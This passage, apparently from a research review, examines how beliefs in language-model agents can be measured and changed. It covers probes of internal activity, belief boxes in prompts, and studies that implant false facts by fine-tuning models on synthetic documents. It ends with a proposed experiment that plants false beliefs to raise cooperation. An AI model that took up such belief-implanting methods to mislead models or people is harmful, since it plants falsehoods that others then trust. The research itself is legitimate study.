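Asking an agent what it believes avoids the inequality but leaves unclear where the answer comes from. In *Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), pairs of language-model agents negotiated job offers and supply contracts. Each deal covered five issues, and each agent had a private table of the points it could earn on each issue. After 160 negotiations, the researchers froze the transcripts and asked a model, in the role of each negotiator, which issue mattered most to the partner.

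The answers were right 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for random guesses. When the question was instead what the partner believed about the negotiator's own priorities, the answers matched the partner's reported belief 72.5% of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that the agents are better at following the conversation than at working out the preferences behind it.

However, one model answered all the questions for both sides, so it may have predicted the partner's answers partly because it reads a transcript the same way in either role. Two different models had conducted the negotiations, so the answers may also differ from whatever guided the original offers, a problem Li and colleagues acknowledge.

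They also found that a correct answer need not come from understanding the partner. They gave the same transcripts to a reader that had not taken part but had its own table of points. When this table matched the partner's, the reader identified the partner's top priority 66.6% of the time. When the reader's priorities were reversed, the figure fell to 51.6%. The reader was partly attributing its own preferences to the partner, which gives the right answer when the two agree. Its stated confidence averaged 0.54 for correct answers and 0.52 for wrong ones, so it was little help in telling them apart.

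The deals alone do not establish that the agents held a false belief. On one of the five issues, both sides wanted the same outcome, yet 76.6% of deals missed it. The agents might have wrongly assumed that their interests conflicted, but they might also have ignored the issue, since a random choice among the deals acceptable to both sides would have missed that outcome about 75% of the time. Pairs with more accurate beliefs about each other reached it more often, in 26.7% of deals compared with 18.8% for less accurate pairs. Li and colleagues measured accuracy but did not vary it, so they do not claim that it caused the better deals.

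A researcher can also write an agent's beliefs into its prompt. Bilgin, Sami and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion*, gave agents a "belief box", a list of statements, each with a strength from 1 to 5. In debates about 46 ethical cases, agents argued more persuasively for a position when the box contained it at full strength. When the box contained the opposite position, raising its strength made agents less persuasive in two of the three models tested.

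The boxes also affected how agents responded to peer pressure, but not consistently. Some agents started with the correct answer to a multiple-choice question at full strength, then debated others who held a wrong answer.

| Share of agents that gave up the correct answer | Against one opponent | Against three opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 | 18.4% | 15.0% |
| Phi-4 | 18.0% | 15.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.2% | 0.6% |

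All three models changed their positions less often when they faced more opponents. In the ethical cases, however, Phi-4 changed its position more often against four opponents than against one.

A belief box is as easy to read as the memories of Doran's agents, but it contains only what the researcher wrote there. Bilgin and colleagues state that by an agent's "belief" they mean the contents of the box. Arguing better for a position in the box does not show that the agent believes it, because an actor would also argue better for a position in a script. The changes of mind are also the agent's own reports, because the researchers asked it for a new belief strength after each round.

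### Reading beliefs from internal activity

Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking inside the network, where researchers can see and change every number. The usual tool is a probe, a small separate model trained to predict whether a sentence is true from the network's internal activity while the network processes it. If the probe succeeds, the network may have its own way of marking sentences as true or false.

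A successful probe could be detecting something other than a belief, so Herrmann and Levinstein set out four criteria for counting an internal pattern as a belief. A pattern can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

| Criterion | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The pattern marks mostly true sentences as true, on questions where the model should know the answer | It marks "Paris is the capital of France" as true |
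| Coherence | Its verdicts fit together logically and survive rewording | It then marks "Paris is not the capital of France" as false |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading it works across subjects | It works for both cities and numbers |
| Use | The model relies on it to decide what to write | Changing it changes the model's answers in a fitting way |

Accuracy alone is a weak test of whether a probe detects beliefs. Azaria and Mitchell built probes that were highly accurate on sentences without negations. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", and the probes' accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

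Even a coherent pattern may represent a property that usually accompanies truth, such as being believed by most Westerners. This ambiguity is especially serious in the study of collective misbelief, where what most people believe differs from what is true. Herrmann and Levinstein recommend validating a method on true beliefs before using it to look for false ones.

The use criterion requires an intervention. Suppose a model advises someone who wants to stay dry to take an umbrella. If researchers shift the model's internal pattern for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, the model should stop recommending the umbrella. But how its advice should change depends on its goals. A model whose goal was to get the person wet would use the same true belief to recommend leaving the umbrella at home. Researchers therefore still have difficulty separating beliefs from values, although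 they now know which internal pattern they have changed.

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) made an early attempt to find beliefs about other people inside a language model, Mistral-7B. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk without Noor seeing. The researchers trained one set of probes to predict whether a statement about the milk was true and another to predict whether Noor believed it.

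The probes worked on the network's attention heads, which carry information between words. They could predict the truth from many heads. They predicted Noor's belief no better than chance from most heads, but with over 80% accuracy from a small group in the middle layers.

Zhu and colleagues then altered the network's activity along directions the probes had found. The most effective direction raised accuracy on questions about characters' false beliefs from 33% to 66%, while a random direction left it at 33%. Accuracy on questions about true beliefs fell from 95% to 85%. The intervention supports the claim that the model used these patterns, but the patterns concerned characters in a story. An agent's own expectation that its partners will cooperate could be stored differently, or not at all.

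### Implanting a false fact

Researchers can also give a model a false belief and then test how firmly the model holds it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (*Believe It or Not*, 2025) tried this with 24 false facts, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is 350 °F.

The researchers compared three methods. The first was a persuasive prompt, the best of 20 that another model had written. The second was direct editing, which changes the parts of the network associated with a particular fact. The third was synthetic document fine-tuning, in which another model writes documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treat the false fact as true. They then trained the model on 40,000 of these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

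To measure how deeply a model holds a belief, they looked for three properties. A model that believes the false baking temperature should use it in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. It should defend the claim when challenged. Its internal activity should also resemble the activity that true statements produce.

Direct editing did poorly throughout. Prompted models used the false fact in related tasks but often abandoned it in a debate or when told to reason from first principles. Their internal activity for the false fact also differed from that for genuine facts. Fine-tuned models usually passed all three tests, and in debates some tried to convince the opposing model that it was wrong.

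If a false prompt changed how much a group of agents cooperated, that alone would not show that a false belief caused the change.

Fine-tuning was also less secure at implanting facts that contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. An implanted belief can therefore guide behaviour in one situation and disappear in another, so researchers should test it in the situation where it is supposed to affect behaviour. The scoring may also make the models' beliefs look more definite than they are, because the researchers used another language model to judge whether each answer fitted the true or the false fact, and left out ambiguous answers.

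A false claim about how often strangers contribute to a shared project doesn't contradict basic knowledge, so it should be relatively easy to implant. But Slocum and colleagues tested models one at a time, with questions, tasks and arguments, whereas a member of a group would also see what the others did in each round.

### False testimony among agents with readable beliefs

Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives*, studied agents whose beliefs an observer can read directly. Five agents in a simulated settlement drew water, mined ore and hauled goods. They followed hand-written rules, and each kept a record of its beliefs and where they had come from. The researchers sent all five agents the same false message about a batch of goods that had never existed. All five received it at the same moment, and the researchers varied how much the agents trusted the message's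 source.

| Trust in the source | What happened to the message | Futile attempts in each of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | All five agents stored it as a belief | 961, 837 and 877 |
| Ignored, so the message went straight into memory | All five agents stored it as a belief | 884, 992 and 897 |
| Negative | All five agents rejected it | 0, 0 and 0 |

The simulation's rules blocked every attempt to act on the goods, so the falsehood wasted effort but did not enter the settlement's official history. The experimenters could trace nearly every attempt back through the stored belief to the original message. This is much stronger evidence about a belief's effects than any of the language model experiments provide, but it shows a harm rather than a benefit.

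The harm lasted because the hand-written agents had no rule for learning from failure. Marsden and colleagues also ran the settlement with a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, controlling the five agents. When a reservation blocked access to a resource, the hand-written agents tried again about 40 times per run, while the language-model agents tried between one and three times. The researchers do not claim that the model understood the refusals, but the hand-written agents' repeated attempts are still poor evidence of how long a false belief would last in a learned agent.

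Replacing the hand-written agents with language models also made the agents' beliefs harder to read. In another test, different sources gave conflicting reports about whether a cistern held sweet or brackish water. The hand-written agents' records showed that one believed the water was sweet and another that it was brackish. The language-model agents could declare up to 12 beliefs at a time, but none ever mentioned the water's quality. Marsden and colleagues concluded that they could not tell from this silence whether the agents had accepted a report, rejected both or ignored the subject.

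### The same cooperation from different causes

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence against inferring individual agents' beliefs from how the whole group behaves. A group of learned agents might cooperate at the same rate as a group of optimistic people, for example, without the agents being optimistic. This matters because individual beliefs can be hard to read, and group behavior is then an obvious substitute.

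Researchers repeated a large Prisoner's Dilemma experiment with language-model agents in place of the human participants. The 625 players were arranged on a grid, and before every round each player saw the previous choices of its four neighbours. The researchers chose a version of Llama 4 from nine models for the main analysis because its overall level of cooperation was closest to that of the human participants.

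Cooperation among the agents fell in the early rounds and then levelled off, as it did among people. The average person cooperated in 36.8% of rounds and the average agent in 29.1%. But people varied much more than the agents did, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points compared with 7.

The agents also followed different rules from people. People's choices depended on how many of their neighbours had just cooperated and on whether they had cooperated themselves. On the grid, agents that had just defected responded to their neighbours in the opposite way from people. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players that chose at random made some results more human-like but did not remove the difference in rules.

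In one hypothetical group of ten, four agents always cooperate and six never do. In another, each agent cooperates 40% of the time because it expects about 40% of the others to cooperate. Both groups average 40% cooperation, but a false belief that more of the others cooperate can raise cooperation only in the second group.

### Four conditions for a beneficial misbelief

A claim that a misbelief benefits a group of learned agents should meet four conditions:

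1. The agents hold the belief.
2. The belief is false.
3. Changing the belief, and nothing else, changes how well the group does.
4. The effect lasts as the agents learn.

The false message in the simulated settlement, which had a harmful effect, nearly meets the first three conditions, but the agents could not learn from their failures. Ilami and Heydari's public goods game does not meet the second condition because nothing in it gave the agents a false belief.

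An experiment could test all four conditions with a game based on the inequality above. Ten agents play for 50 rounds. In each round, each agent can pay 4 tokens towards a project. If at least seven agents pay, each payer receives 10 tokens. Otherwise, the payers lose their tokens. Agents that don't pay always receive nothing.

Suppose agents with no information about earlier groups each pay half the time. At least seven of the ten then pay in about 17% of rounds. If a given agent pays, the chance of success is about 25%, because only six of the other nine need to do the same. An agent that knows this expects to get back about 2.5 tokens for its 4, so it doesn't pay. An agent that wrongly thinks earlier groups succeeded 80% of the time expects about 8 tokens, so it pays.

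The experimenters could implant these beliefs by fine-tuning copies of a model on synthetic documents about the earlier groups. The next table shows what should happen in the first round if agents try to maximise what they value. Agents value tokens unless the documents change what they value.

| What the agents receive | Chance of success if they pay, as they see it | Total for the group |
|---|---|---|
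| No information about earlier groups | Unknown | −7 on average |
| Documents with the true success rate of 17% | 25% | 0 |
| Documents with a false success rate of 80% | About 80% | 60 |
| Documents with the true rate that also praise successful teams | 25% | 0, or 60 if success becomes worth more than about 16 tokens to them |
| Documents with the true rate, and a pledge that takes effect only if seven sign | Unimportant, because signing is safe | 60 |

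To check that the agents hold the belief, the experimenters would ask them before the first round to choose between two bets. One pays 10 tokens if another group with the same training succeeds, and the other pays 10 tokens with a stated probability. By varying that probability, the experimenters could find out how likely an agent thinks success is, regardless of how much it values success. They would first check whether the agent values tokens by offering it simple choices, such as 10 tokens or 5.

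The experimenters could supplement the bets with the tests that Slocum and colleagues used, for example by asking how many tokens an organiser should set aside to pay 100 new groups and then challenging the answer. If agents trained on the false rate paid for the project but bet as if success were unlikely, the documents would have changed something other than their beliefs. The documents that praise successful teams provide an example of a change in values, so the experimenters can check whether they can use the bets to distinguish it from a change in beliefs.

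In the second condition, the agents would hold a false belief about the earlier groups and a related expectation that their own group will succeed. The experimenters should measure both, because the expectation may be self-fulfilling and only the belief about the earlier groups is certain to stay false.

For the third condition, the true and false documents should have the same style and length and differ only in the success rate and its direct consequences. The experimenters should randomly assign the documents to copies of the model. A hundred groups made from one fine-tuned model would all share any chance effects of its training, so the experimenters should train perhaps ten models for each condition and count each model as one observation. The groups with a pledge allow a comparison between false beliefs and true beliefs combined with a suitable rule.

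The fourth condition requires the agents to see how many others pay in each round. After 25 rounds, the experimenters would tell half of the misled groups the true success rate of the earlier groups. These groups should still keep paying, because by then their members have watched their own group succeed, and none would gain by stopping.

The experimenters could then change the game so that success rewards every agent, including those that paid nothing. If all ten pay, any one of them would now earn more by not paying. The gain might disappear as the agents learned this, or it might last only while misled newcomers arrived quickly enough to replace those that had learned.

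The experimenters could also train the misled models further, rewarding them for the tokens they earn, and then repeat the bets. If the models still paid but no longer accepted the false success rate, the false belief would have started their cooperation without being needed to maintain it.
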